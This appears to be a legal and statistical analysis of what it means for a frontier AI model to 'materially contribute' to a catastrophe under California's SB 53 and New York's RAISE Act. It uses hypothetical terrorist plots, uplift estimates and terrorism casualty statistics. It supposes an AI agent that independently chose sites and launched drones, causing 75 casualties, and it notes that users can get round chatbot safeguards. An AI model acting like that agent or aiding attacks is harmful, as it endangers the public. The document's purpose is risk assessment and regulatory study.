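A developer's activity with "a frontier model" must contribute to the harm, and the incident must involve "a frontier model" engaged in the listed conduct, but the wording also leaves open whether these must be the same model. On a literal reading, a company whose chatbot only helped choose the date of an attack could be covered because a competitor's chatbot gave expert help with the weapon. A court would probably reject that reading, since a developer has little means of assessing what a competitor's model might do.

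The word "materially" must exclude some contributions. SB 53 omits the word from its whistleblower protections, which require an employee to show only that protected activity was "a contributing factor" in retaliation. Elsewhere, both laws use "material" or "materially" for false statements, changes to a safety framework and increases in risk that are large enough to matter. A developer would argue from those uses that a contribution must be important. The attorney general could reply that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours a lower standard.

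### Harm done with other software

Under the exclusion, harm that a model causes together with other programs doesn't count if the model "did not materially contribute" to it, a phrase that both AGORA and the New York State Senate give. The wording is awkward, but it suggests that the legislatures thought a model could be one real cause of a harm among several without materially contributing to it.

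In the drone run, the AI agent couldn't carry out the attack without the flight software that keeps the drones in the air. The exclusion still doesn't help the agent's developer, because the agent chose the sites and launched the drones. If a conventional program had run the whole attack and the model had only translated its menus, the exclusion would apply.

SB 1047 had a broader version of this exclusion. The text both houses passed, as published by the California Legislature, referred to "other software, including other models". It also measured the model's contribution to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The current laws measure the contribution to the harm itself and don't mention other models.

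The omission of "including other models" from the current laws probably makes little difference to the assembled plot. An AI model is software in the ordinary sense, but three chatbots that people consult one after another are not obviously working "in combination". Both laws define deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software", which suggests a technical connection. Whether or not the exclusion applies, the question for each developer is whether its model materially contributed, because the main definition already requires that. The exclusion does not excuse a developer whose model did so merely because other models contributed too.

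### The causation words in earlier bills

The New York State Senate's copies of the RAISE bills and the California texts show how the required link between developer and harm changed.

| Text | Link between the AI and the harm | Rule on a person who inflicts the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as passed in August 2024, then vetoed | "caused or materially enabled" | None in the definition |
| RAISE bill as introduced in March 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | The developer's activities must have made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" |
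| 2025 RAISE text | "caused or materially enabled" | Three conditions, described below |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft and as enacted | "materially contribute" | None in the definition |
| Amended RAISE Act | "materially contribute" | None in the definition |

Enabling something normally means making it possible, while contributing to it only means adding to it. A chatbot that saves an experienced weapon-maker a week of work contributes to the attack but doesn't enable it. The newer wording therefore probably lowered the standard, at least for attackers who could have managed without the model.

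The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold him, and experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. Federal law increased the sentence if death "results from" the drug. The Court held that this phrase normally requires proof that the victim would have lived without the drug, and pointed out that Congress could have written "contributes to" instead. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both use "materially contribute."

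California's legislature seems to have left this standard unchanged while it narrowed other parts of the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis shows that "materially contribute" was already in that month's draft, and the phrase remained after the bill was changed to say "single incident". The committee's September analysis doesn't list the phrase among the concessions to the bill's opponents.

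New York's 2025 RAISE text had an explicit rule for harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor", such as a terrorist who used a chatbot's advice. That harm counted against the developer only if all three of these conditions were met:

- the developer's activities were "a substantial factor" in bringing it about;
- the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as "a probable consequence" of those activities;
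- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

The word "probable" would have given a developer a strong argument. It is foreseeable that a few of a chatbot's millions of users will plan violence, but no particular attack is probable. Under the bill as introduced, which had no such condition, it would have been enough for the chatbot to make an attack substantially easier.

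The 2026 amendment removed the whole rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul threatened to veto the bill unless California's law replaced its entire text, and that she and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed to replace much of it. New York probably adopted California's phrase "materially contribute" as part of that deal, without separately debating causation.

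The attorney general could argue that deleting the rule removed a protection for developers, so a criminal's involvement no longer calls for special proof. A developer could argue that the ordinary law on intervening crimes now applies, particularly since the amended Act preserves developers' right to blame another person. The attorney general has the better argument on the specific conditions, because a court should not restore "probable consequence" to a text that no longer contains it.

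The new wording narrowed part of the definition. Both SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text covered a model that acted with little or no human involvement in ways that would amount to "aiding and abetting" a crime if a human had done the same. The current laws drop those words. The link they require between the developer and the harm may be looser, but it applies to a shorter list of conduct.

### But-for cause

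The strictest candidate is the but-for test, which counts something as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. In the assembled plot, if each of the three developers' models supplied a different part and the attack needed all of them, removing any one would have stopped it, so all three developers meet the test. If all three models supplied the same information, removing one would have changed nothing, so none of the developers meets the test, and each could argue that the other two models' help was enough.

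Courts make an exception for that situation when each cause would have been enough by itself. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, goes further and can treat something as a cause if it was a necessary part of one set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Suppose no single model's contribution was enough for the attack, but any two of the three would have been. No model was essential, but each can count because it was a necessary part of a sufficient pair. Under the *Restatement*, a defendant whose part was trivial is normally not liable.

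A strict but-for test would also excuse most developers, because an attacker could try another chatbot if one refused. The legislatures do not seem to have wanted that result, since the exclusion for publicly accessible information disregards what other foundation models could have supplied. Given this exclusion and the word "contribute", a court is unlikely to require but-for causation in every case.

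### The substantial-factor test in California and New York

California normally requires a defendant's conduct to have been a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. To meet this standard, the contribution only has to be "more than negligible or theoretical", according to the notes in Justia's *CACI No. 430. Causation*, a copy of the state's standard jury instruction. Those notes also quote a ruling that even "a very minor force" counts if it does cause harm.

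The substantial-factor test usually includes the but-for requirement. California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *430. Causation*, a law firm's copy of the same notes, quotes a statement that the test "subsumes" that requirement. A defendant is therefore normally not liable if the same harm would have happened anyway, with an exception for cases where several causes were each enough to produce the harm.

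The leading case on many small exposures is the California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997). Charles Rutherford had worked with sheet metal in a naval shipyard for decades, breathed asbestos from several companies' products and died of lung cancer. The jury assigned Owens-Illinois 1.2 percent of the fault. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois Inc*, the trial judge had given a burden-shifting instruction, under which, once the family had shown certain basic facts, the company had to prove that its asbestos was not a legal cause of the injury.

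The California Supreme Court held that the instruction was wrong but let the verdict stand. It saw no need to shift the burden of proof because it allowed claimants to prove causation another way. Nobody can trace a cancer to particular fibres, so a claimant who proves exposure to a company's product can succeed by showing that, in reasonable medical probability, the exposure was a substantial factor in the *risk* of cancer.

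The assembled plot would probably meet the requirement under this approach, even if one model's help was much smaller than the others'. But the attackers must have used the help, because an expert answer that they read and ignored contributed nothing. In *Bockrath v. Aldrich Chemical* (1999), a worker with bone-marrow cancer sued at least 55 companies whose products he said he had handled. The court required him to allege, for each product, that it had entered his body and had been a substantial factor in his illness. A prosecutor or assessor should likewise connect each model's answers to something the attackers did.

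New York uses the same term, and its standard jury instruction also accepts a small contribution unless it is slight or trivial, but its highest court has been stricter about evidence. In *Nemeth v. Brenntag North America* (2022), a woman had used asbestos-contaminated talcum powder for years and later died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The Court of Appeals overturned the verdict for her family because their experts had not shown that the powder exposed her to enough asbestos to cause the disease. By analogy, a New York court might not accept that a model's help was material just because the attackers consulted it often. The attorney general would need evidence of what the help changed, such as a failed attempt that succeeded after the model corrected it.

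A California court is likely to start with the substantial-factor test because its judges know it well. Under that test, "materially contribute" would cover help that a reasonable person would count among the causes of the casualties, even if it played a minor part. This interpretation fits the two laws better than requiring the model to be the main cause, because neither legislature wrote that requirement.

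### Material contribution in English and Canadian law

The words "materially contributed" are more familiar in English and Scottish law, where they go back to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A steelworker in a Scottish foundry developed a lung disease from silica dust. Most of the dust came from a hammer, for which his employer was not at fault, but some came from grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to maintain. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held the employer liable because the grinder dust had contributed materially to the disease. Lord Reid treated any contribution as material unless it was too small to count in law.

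If an American court adopted that definition, all three developers in the assembled plot would easily meet it, as long as each model's help played some real part. But the comparison is limited, because more dust makes a lung disease worse, whereas more advice to attackers does not necessarily cause more casualties. One useful answer might make a difference at one stage of an attack, and ten more might add nothing.

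*Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) went further. Several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and scientists could not determine which exposure had caused their mesothelioma. The House of Lords allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the *risk* of the disease. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), the UK Supreme Court applied the rule to a single employer whose asbestos had increased a woman's risk by only 18 percent.

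That reasoning would matter if the attackers in the assembled plot had deleted their chats. Police might then know that one of the three models had supplied the decisive information, but not which one. Under *Fairchild*, each developer could count as a contributor because each had increased the risk. This is harder to argue under the AI laws, because the developer's activity must contribute to death or injury, not only to the risk of it.

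A developer mostly avoids this difficulty when assessing risk in advance, because the definition of catastrophic risk concerns what a model may do, and nobody has to identify the source of a particular answer. The developer does face it when deciding whether a past attack is a reportable incident.

Canada allows the relaxed test in fewer cases. In *Clements v. Clements* (2012), a man was riding an overloaded motorcycle too fast when a nail came out of the rear tyre, and his wife, who was his passenger, suffered a severe brain injury in the crash. The trial judge could not find that careful riding would have prevented her injury, but held him liable for contributing to the risk. The Supreme Court of Canada ordered a new trial. It kept the but-for test as the general rule and allowed liability for increased risk only where there are two or more wrongdoers, the victim would have escaped harm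 but for their combined negligence, and the victim can't prove which of them caused it.

The assembled plot resembles that exception only if the developers were negligent. Neither AI law requires negligence, since a careful developer's deployment can contribute to a catastrophe as much as a careless one's. The courts in *Fairchild* and *Clements* relaxed the rules largely because it seemed unfair for proven wrongdoers to escape liability to an injured person. A dispute over a missing incident report has no injured claimant, and the deployment itself may not have been wrongful. An American court would therefore have less reason to adopt these relaxed rules than the simpler rule in *Bonnington*.

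### Market share and the totals across victims

The California Supreme Court's 4–3 decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) comes closest to considering harm across a whole group of victims. Two women said they had developed cancer because their mothers took diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriage, but they could not identify who made the pills. Under the court's rule, companies that together supplied a substantial share of the market each pay in proportion to their own share, according to *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980)*, a summary in Arizona State University's library. A company can avoid paying by proving that it could not have made the pills.

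The idea is that a company with 20 percent of the market will pay some women whom its pills never harmed and pay too little to others, but over many claims its payments should roughly match the harm it did. Five years later, in *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons*, the California Supreme Court held that a maker with 10 percent of sales did not have a substantial share. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989), New York's highest court adopted its own version based on the national market, under which a company pays its share even if it can prove that a particular victim's mother took another company's pills.

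Market-share liability would not let anyone combine the plotters' 120 casualties. Each claimant sues over her own injury, and the court uses a company's market share to decide what it pays her. The rule is also meant for cases where no one can tell whose product caused the injury, and everyone knows which chatbot the plotters used. Even if the chat logs had disappeared and one developer had 40 percent of all chatbot use, its statistical share would be 48 casualties, which is below the threshold and still spread over 40 incidents.

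Market-share liability also fits the assembled plot poorly. It works for DES because different companies' pills were essentially the same, while chatbots differ in the information they can provide and the requests they refuse. New York's Court of Appeals refused for a similar reason to apply market-share liability to the makers of handguns used in crimes in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Guns are not identical products, and a maker's share of sales did not show how much its marketing had increased the risk.

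The table separates the help each standard gives to one victim from any power to add up harm to different victims.

| Standard | What it relaxes for one victim | Does it combine different victims? | The assembled plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for cause | Nothing | No | Passes if the attack needed each model's part |
| California's substantial factor | A minor contribution is enough | No | Probably passes if the attackers used each model's help |
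| *Rutherford* | Contribution to the risk of cancer is enough | No | Not directly applicable |
| New York's substantial factor | A small contribution is enough, with good evidence of its effect | No | Passes if the evidence shows what each model changed |
| *Bonnington* | Anything more than trivial is enough | No | Passes |
| *Fairchild* | A material increase in risk can be enough | No | Could pass even if nobody knows whose help was decisive |
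| *Clements* | The same, with several negligent parties | No | Passes only if the developers were negligent |
| *Sindell* | The victim need not identify the maker | Only in the sense that payments even out over many claims | Poor fit, because the models differ |

None of these standards combines injuries to different people into one injury. A public nuisance claim can address harm to a whole community, but it is a separate claim and does not define "materially contribute".

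### Many helpers for one attack, and one helper for many attacks

The two forms of distributed uplift therefore lead to different results. In the assembled plot, several models help with one attack. Because "contribute" normally allows for more than one cause, each developer can meet the definition by itself if its own part was material and reached more than 50 people.

There could still be a gap if the help came from enough developers. If 30 companies' models each gave only trivial help but together made an attack possible, AI would have played a decisive part, yet perhaps no single developer would have contributed materially. An assessor could not add the 30 pieces of help together, because the laws consider one developer's activity at a time. An attacker might spread questions across chatbots in this way to avoid detection.

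Suppose chat logs prove that one model made a material difference to all 40 attacks by the unconnected plotters. The developer has then contributed to 120 casualties, but to only three in any one incident. Neither a stronger contribution to each attack nor a lower standard for "materially" would change the number of casualties per incident.

A lawyer for the victims could try to avoid the problem by arguing that deployment was one continuous act that contributed to all 120 casualties. That fairly describes the contributor, but the casualties must also arise from a single incident, so the argument still depends on the weak reading of "incident" that counts the whole deployment as one.

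If the chatbot made only a trivial difference to each of 40 plotters, adding those differences together doesn't make any of them material. A few of the attacks might still have failed without the chatbot, even if nobody could identify which ones. An estimate of how many could inform a risk assessment, but it couldn't establish that the chatbot contributed to the casualties in a particular attack.

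The bombing cell combines both forms, since its members asked many questions and carried out many attacks. The assessor can add up all the chatbot's answers that helped with one bombing, including an answer the cell relied on in all 12, so a material contribution is easier to prove than it is for the plotters. Even if the assessor proves it, the cell stays below the threshold because the largest total in one bombing is 14.

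### The attacker's free choice

A developer could accept all this and still argue that a terrorist's own decision breaks the chain of causation between its model and the deaths. The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic statement of this principle in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They argued that a person normally has not caused a result if it came about through someone else's later free, deliberate and informed act. English criminal law follows this principle closely. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin had not caused the death of the adult who chose to inject it.

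American courts have applied similar reasoning to bombings. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued companies connected with the fertiliser in the bomb. A federal appeals court held that the bombers' crime was not foreseeable to the companies and superseded anything they had done. A year later, another federal appeals court rejected a claim against fertiliser makers over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

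The usual reply is that a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against it. In *Landeros v. Flood* (1976), a doctor failed to recognise that a baby's injuries came from abuse, and the baby went home and was beaten again. The California Supreme Court held that the later crimes would not relieve him of liability if he should have foreseen them. In *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983), student employees stole chemicals from a poorly secured school laboratory, and a younger child found them and was burned. New York's highest court reasoned similarly, because the risk of theft was what made security necessary.

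Foreseeability is easier to prove against an AI developer than it was against the fertiliser makers. Large developers test whether their models will help with weapons because they expect some users to ask, and federal investigators have shown that users can get round the safeguards. A jury has also held a defendant responsible for failing to prevent an attack. In 2005 a New York jury found the Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, 68 percent at fault for the 1993 bombing and the terrorists 32 percent. The Court of Appeals overturned the result in 2011 because the agency had governmental immunity for its security decisions.

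The strongest reply is that the statutes' weapons item covers expert-level assistance with making or releasing a weapon, and the person who receives that assistance will usually be the one who decides to use the weapon. If that decision always broke the chain of causation, a model's help to terrorists would almost never be a material contribution, and the weapons item would cover little beyond accidents and the acts of other machines. The legislatures must therefore have expected the item to cover some cases in which a human attacker uses a model's help to cause the casualties.

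The attacker's free choice may still matter when the model's help was remote. If a chatbot translated a terrorist's rental agreement, its help was connected with the attack, but a court could reasonably say that, because of the terrorist's later decisions, the translation did not materially contribute to the deaths. This argument becomes weaker the more closely the model's help relates to the weapon itself.

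The argument is weakest for the drone run, because the user made their decision before the agent acted. Once the agent had started, no person chose the sites or launched the drones, so the developer can't argue that a later human choice came between its model and the 75 casualties.

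## Measuring help that is spread over many attacks

If one model helped a little with each of several hundred attacks, the records of any single attack may not show that the help made a difference. An assessor can still estimate the difference across the group, much as doctors can show that a drug prevents heart attacks without knowing which patients it saved. The estimate needs a baseline of what the attackers would have achieved without the model.

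### Public information as the baseline

Under both laws, a risk doesn't count if it comes from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. This exclusion affects the choice of baseline. The wording is the same in AGORA's copy of SB 53 and in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an account of the amended RAISE Act by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

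A foundation model is any general-purpose AI model, including one too small to be a frontier model. The baseline therefore includes websites, books and search engines, but not chatbots. A developer can't defend itself by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot or a free, downloadable model would have given the same answer.

Developers already compare their models with public sources. In March 2026 Google responded to a study in which chatbots had helped to plot attacks. Its spokesperson said an internal review found that the current version of Gemini gave no "actionable" help beyond what a library or an ordinary web search would supply, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). OpenAI said much the same about the Las Vegas bombing. The argument has some force, since experts told the German broadcaster DW that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find bomb-making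 information without AI.

But the exclusion covers "information", and a chatbot can do more than repeat facts. It can tailor advice to what a user has and knows, find the mistake in a failed attempt, or put the steps of a plan in order.

| What the model provides | Does the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| A fact or passage that also appears in a public source | Yes |
| A summary of many scattered public sources | Unclear, because each fact is public but the combination may not be |
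| Advice fitted to the user's own materials, skills or target | Probably not |
| Correction of the user's mistake | Probably not, unless a public source describes the same mistake and the remedy |
| A plan for a particular attack | Probably not |
| Actions that an AI agent takes itself | No, because the risk comes from what the agent does |

A developer would reply that a plan is also information in the ordinary sense, and that each piece of a tailored answer is probably on the web. An analysis for the California Legislature slightly supports this reply, because it describes the exclusion broadly, as covering information "outputted by the model".

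The narrower reading is still better. The weapons item in the statutory list covers "expert-level assistance", while the exclusion uses the word "information", and the legislatures presumably chose different words for a reason. The exclusion also requires a similar form, and one page of advice written for a particular person is not similar in form to a hundred web pages. Much of an expert's work is applying published knowledge to a particular problem, so if the exclusion covered that too, the weapons item would cover little.

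Neither law explains how to treat text that a chatbot wrote and someone then posted on a website. If the website counts as the source, the exclusion will grow as AI-written text spreads. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 used the web as it was in about 2023 for comparison, which avoids this problem because the baseline is fixed. The statutes use the present tense, so their baseline probably changes as the web does. An assessor who relies on the exclusion should keep a dated copy of each public source and check who wrote it.

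A model's help usually mixes public facts with tailored advice. The simplest way to separate them is to compare attackers who had the model with similar people who had only a search engine. Both groups can find the public facts, so any difference between them comes from what the model added.

### A worked estimate for 300 attempts

Suppose 300 people attempt similar attacks in one year, all with help from the same chatbot. An attempt succeeds if it causes at least one casualty, and successful attempts cause four casualties on average. The chatbot raises the success rate of these attempts from 10% to 15%.

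| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Success rate | 10% | 15% | 5 percentage points |
| Successful attacks | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Casualties, at four per success | 120 | 180 | 60 |

A lawyer could fairly say that the chatbot caused about 60 extra casualties, which is more than 50. But those casualties are spread over 15 separate attacks, an average of four each, so they do not arise from a single incident.

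It is also impossible to tell which 15 of the 45 successful attacks needed the chatbot. The other 30 would have succeeded anyway, so with no other evidence, the chance that any one of the 45 would have failed without the chatbot is one in three. Someone who had to prove that this was more likely than not would lose all 45 cases, even though 15 of the attacks probably did need the chatbot. The chance exceeds one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the success rate, to above 20%.

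That third is only approximate. If the chatbot gave some people bad advice, it might have made 20 attacks succeed and five others fail. The net difference would still be 15, but 20 of the 45 successes would have needed the chatbot. It may also have played a real part in some attacks that would have succeeded without it, and a court might count that as a material contribution. Chat logs, unlike success rates, can show whether it played such a part.

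The same arithmetic applies to the unconnected plotters, whose 40 attacks caused 120 casualties. If only a third of those attacks needed the chatbot, it added about 40 casualties. A law that added up casualties from separate attacks but counted only the extra ones would still not cover the plotters. To account for 51 of the 120 casualties, the chatbot would have to raise the success rate by about 74%, for example from 10% to just over 17%.

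A chatbot can also increase harm in ways that a success rate doesn't measure. Some people might never have tried without it. If only 250 of the 300 would have made an attempt without the chatbot, there would have been 25 successes and 100 casualties, and the increase in casualties with the chatbot would be 80 instead of 60. If the chatbot also raised the average number of casualties per success from four to five, the total with it would be 225 and the increase would be 125. An assessor should therefore estimate the number of attempts, the success rate and the casualties per success separately.

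*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, partly because people use the word for different research questions. A report that a chatbot gave "50% uplift" could refer to the success rate in the table, faster planning, or higher marks from an expert. Only some of these measures can be used to estimate casualties.

The table also assumes that the assessor knows the baseline. Suppose the 10% was estimated from another 300 attackers who had no chatbot, 30 of whom succeeded. From chance variation alone, the 95% range would then run from slightly below zero to about 31 extra attacks, or up to about 120 extra casualties, so the assessor could not rule out that the chatbot had made no difference.

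Records of real attacks would be harder to interpret. Attackers decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may be less skilled or more careful than the others. Many failed attempts also go unrecorded, because the person gives up and nobody finds out. If police learn of nearly every success but only some of the failures, the success rates of both groups will look too high, and comparing them will be misleading if missing failures are more common in one group.

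### From many small attacks to the risk of a large one

An assessor doesn't always need to know which attacks the model made possible. The statutes define a catastrophic *risk*, so a developer has to consider whether its model could contribute to a single future incident with more than 50 casualties. More successful attacks mean more chances for one of them to be that large. This argument does not depend on adding up casualties from separate attacks, so it avoids the difficulty with "single incident".

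Suppose one successful attack in 100 causes more than 50 casualties, and the attacks are independent. The chance that at least one of 30 successful attacks is that large is 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. With 45 attacks, the chance is 1 − 0.99^45, or about 36%.

Research on terrorism shows that the assumed figure of one in 100 is reasonable. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed a database of more than 28,000 attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2006. It found that attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large events are rare but much more common than you would expect from the average. Among attacks that killed or injured anyone, the average had about 12 casualties and the largest had more than 5,000.

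The researchers described the large attacks with a power law, in which the frequency of attacks of size x is proportional to x^(−α). For the number killed or injured, α was about 2.5, so each time the size doubles, the number of attacks at least that large falls by a factor of nearly three. Attacks with more than 100 casualties are therefore about a third as common as attacks with more than 50.

Of the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured anyone, 478 killed or injured at least 47 people. The fitted curve gives the share above 50:

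478 / 10,878 × (51 / 47)^(−1.48) ≈ 3.9%

The 3.9% figure is too high for the statutory test because it includes minor injuries. Counting only deaths gives a figure that is too low. Of 9,101 deadly attacks, 547 killed at least 12 people, and the curve for deaths implies that about 0.8% killed more than 50. Those attacks are about 0.7% of all attacks that hurt anyone. The share with more than 50 people killed or *seriously* injured must therefore lie between 0.7% and 3.9%, which puts one in 100 towards the low end of the range.

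A later study with more data supports the lower figure. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, examined 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. About 8.3% killed ten or more people, and the fitted power law again implies that about 0.8% kill more than 50.

| Share of successful attacks above 50 casualties | Chance of at least one in 30 attacks | Chance of at least one in 45 attacks |
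|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (deaths only) | 19% | 27% |
| 1% (the example) | 26% | 36% |
| 3.9% (deaths and all injuries) | 70% | 83% |

The database also counts attacks in a way that suits the statutes, because it comes close to treating a "single incident" as a single attack. Each entry is an attack on one target in one city on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 appear as three entries.

The chance that an attack causes many casualties depends heavily on the weapon. The curves that Clauset and colleagues fitted imply that, among attacks that hurt anyone, about 8% of those using explosives killed or injured more than 50 people, compared with about 0.7% of those using firearms and 0.2% of those using knives. Drones had no separate category. An assessor who used the overall figure for every weapon would understate the risk from would-be bombers and overstate the risk from people planning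 stabbings.

### Whether that risk is foreseeable and material

The rise from 26% to 36% measures how much more likely a large attack becomes. The statutory definition concerns something slightly different, which is the risk that the developer will materially contribute to one. The example gives two estimates of that risk:

- If the model contributes only to attacks that would have failed without it, the 15 extra attacks matter. The chance that at least one of them has more than 50 casualties is 1 − 0.99^15, or about 14%.
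- If the model's help played a material part in all 45 attacks, the chance is the full 36%.

The first estimate is higher than the ten-point rise because the rise excludes years when one of the other 30 attacks would have been large anyway. Under the reading of "materially contribute" that a court is likely to adopt, the true figure would be between 14% and 36%, depending on how many attackers relied on the model's help.

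Neither law gives a number for "material", but a one-in-seven chance of more than 50 casualties is hard to call immaterial. The risk also seems foreseeable, because the developer does not have to predict which attack will be large. Clauset and Woodard showed how strongly the number of attacks affects the risk of an extreme one. They estimated the chance of at least one attack from 2012 to 2021 as deadly as the 2001 attack on New York, with 2,749 or more deaths. The ranges come from three curves that all fitted the historical data.

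| Deadly attacks per year worldwide | Chance of an attack that large within ten years |
|---|---|
| About 400 | 4–12% |
| About 2,000 | 19–46% |
| About 10,000 | 64–94% |

No attack that large happened in those ten years, even though deadly attacks were frequent for much of the period, which is some reason to prefer the lower estimates. The choice of curve matters much less at 50 casualties, because the database contains hundreds of attacks about that size or larger and an assessor doesn't have to extrapolate far.

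The weakest number in the example is the 300 attempts. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism counted at least eleven AI-assisted plots. With 11 attempts instead of 300 and everything else unchanged, the chance of a large attack that needed the chatbot falls from 14% to about 0.5%, and the chance of one that it merely helped with is about 1.6%. A developer could argue that such a risk is not material, but a regulator might disagree because an attack with more than 50 casualties is so serious.

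The result therefore depends heavily on how many people will use the model for attacks, and over what period. The laws set no period, and a steady risk adds up to more over ten years than over one. A developer should state the period it used, such as the time it expects to offer the model. The developer has better information than anyone else on the number of attempts, because it can count the accounts that ask for this kind of help.

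A developer can have a duty to assess the risk of a series of attacks even if the harm they cause turns out not to be reportable. Suppose that a developer had expected the plotters' 40 successful attacks and had no reason to think they would all be small. If each attack had a one in 100 chance of causing more than 50 casualties, the chance that at least one would do so was about 33%, so the developer should have assessed the risk, provided that the model's conduct was on the statutory list. Each attack actually caused three casualties. Because the large incident never happened, the 120 casualties are probably not harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which the reporting duty covers.

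This calculation is harder to apply to the bombing cell because one group carried out all 12 bombings. The group's skill and choice of targets affected each attack, so a worldwide average is a poor predictor of what it would do next. An assessor would learn more from the cell's own record and from what it asked the chatbot. The calculation is unnecessary for the drone run and the assembled plot, because the drone run probably exceeds 50 casualties in one incident and the assembled plot certainly does.

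### Objections to the argument from many attacks

The argument still applies only to the conduct listed in the laws. If a chatbot only advises people on conventional bombs, the chance of a large bombing could be 90% without being a catastrophic risk under either law. The argument matters for models that give expert-level help with listed weapons, or for agents that commit listed crimes without supervision, and there is very little historical data on either. Only 19 of the attacks in the database that hurt anyone used chemical or biological weapons. These killed or injured an average of 274 people, but nearly all of those casualties come from the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, and Clauset and colleagues warn that its recorded figure is too high. The other 18 attacks averaged about 11 casualties. The database has no data on unsupervised AI agents.

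Attacks may not be independent of one another. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014), a published response to Clauset and Woodard, cites research that models terrorism as a "self-exciting" process, in which one attack makes others more likely for a time. Attacks planned with the same chatbot may also succeed or fail together, because it may give everyone the same good or bad advice. After the first attack, the developer may block the kind of request involved, which would stop many later attacks.

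Clustering makes at least one large attack less likely but makes several large attacks more likely. Suppose there is an even chance of no successful attacks or 90 of them, instead of a steady 45. The average is the same, but the chance of at least one attack with more than 50 casualties falls from 36% to about 30%. If the baseline is equally uneven, with either none or 60 successes, the baseline chance falls from 26% to about 23%. The model still raises the risk, by about seven points instead of ten.

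The objection about novices is more serious. The 15 extra attacks come from people who would have failed without the chatbot, so they are probably less capable than the 30 who would have succeeded anyway, and their attacks may rarely be large. If only one in 500 of the extra attacks exceeded 50 casualties, the chance that any of the 15 did so would be 3% instead of 14%. The overall chance of such an attack would then rise only from 26% to 28%.

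Some evidence counts against this objection. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2009) examined attacks by nearly 400 terrorist groups from 1968 to 2008. Larger and more experienced groups attacked more often, but their individual attacks were not deadlier, and a large attack was as likely to come from a small group as from a big one. If experience makes so little difference to the size of attacks, novices' attacks may follow the same heavy-tailed distribution.

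But even a small terrorist organisation has members who can divide the work, unlike a lone novice with a chatbot, and the groups in the study had all carried out attacks. Tactics matter too. Suicide bombings in the earlier database killed or injured 41 people on average, compared with 14 for other explosive attacks. An assessor should therefore calculate the risk twice, once using the historical share for the extra attacks and once using a much lower share, and treat the lower result as a serious possibility.

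Clauset and Gleditsch also explain why larger groups attack more often. They argue that each attack needs people to plan and carry it out, so the number of members limits how often a group can attack. They think better technology can ease that limit but not remove it. An AI agent that chose sites and launched drones by itself might ease it much further than earlier technology did. In a case like the drone run, the main uplift might therefore be that one person can launch more attacks, which a study that compared only success rates would miss.

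These objections make the numbers less certain but do not defeat the argument as it applies to a widely used model that gives listed help. They do make a count of small attacks alone weak evidence of a catastrophic risk, so an assessor also needs some reason to think that the people the model helps could cause a large attack.

### What uplift studies have measured

The rise from 10% to 15% is hypothetical, and there seems to be no measured figure to replace it for conventional attacks. No developer or government institute appears to have published a controlled trial of how much a model helps people carry out bombings or drone attacks.

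Neither the GAO tests described earlier nor Antonia Juelich's interviews with former Boko Haram members had a comparison group. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism found that chatbots refused about 80% of queries on explosives, according to DW. A refusal rate helps judge safeguards, but it doesn't measure uplift, because an answer may be useless and a person who is refused can ask again.

Developers have mostly studied other weapons. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a survey of seven developers, found that only Anthropic had reported a trial with human participants. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with only basic internet resources and others with a version of Claude without safeguards. According to the institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*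 (2025), Meta reported tests on a category that includes explosives as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but gave no details or numerical results.

The closest work by a developer on conventional attacks is Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which describes new evaluations that include engineering drones to hit a moving target. The company says models could do some military and intelligence tasks that previously only scarce, highly trained experts could do. That makes uplift plausible, but capability tests do not measure how much more often an attacker would succeed with a model's help.

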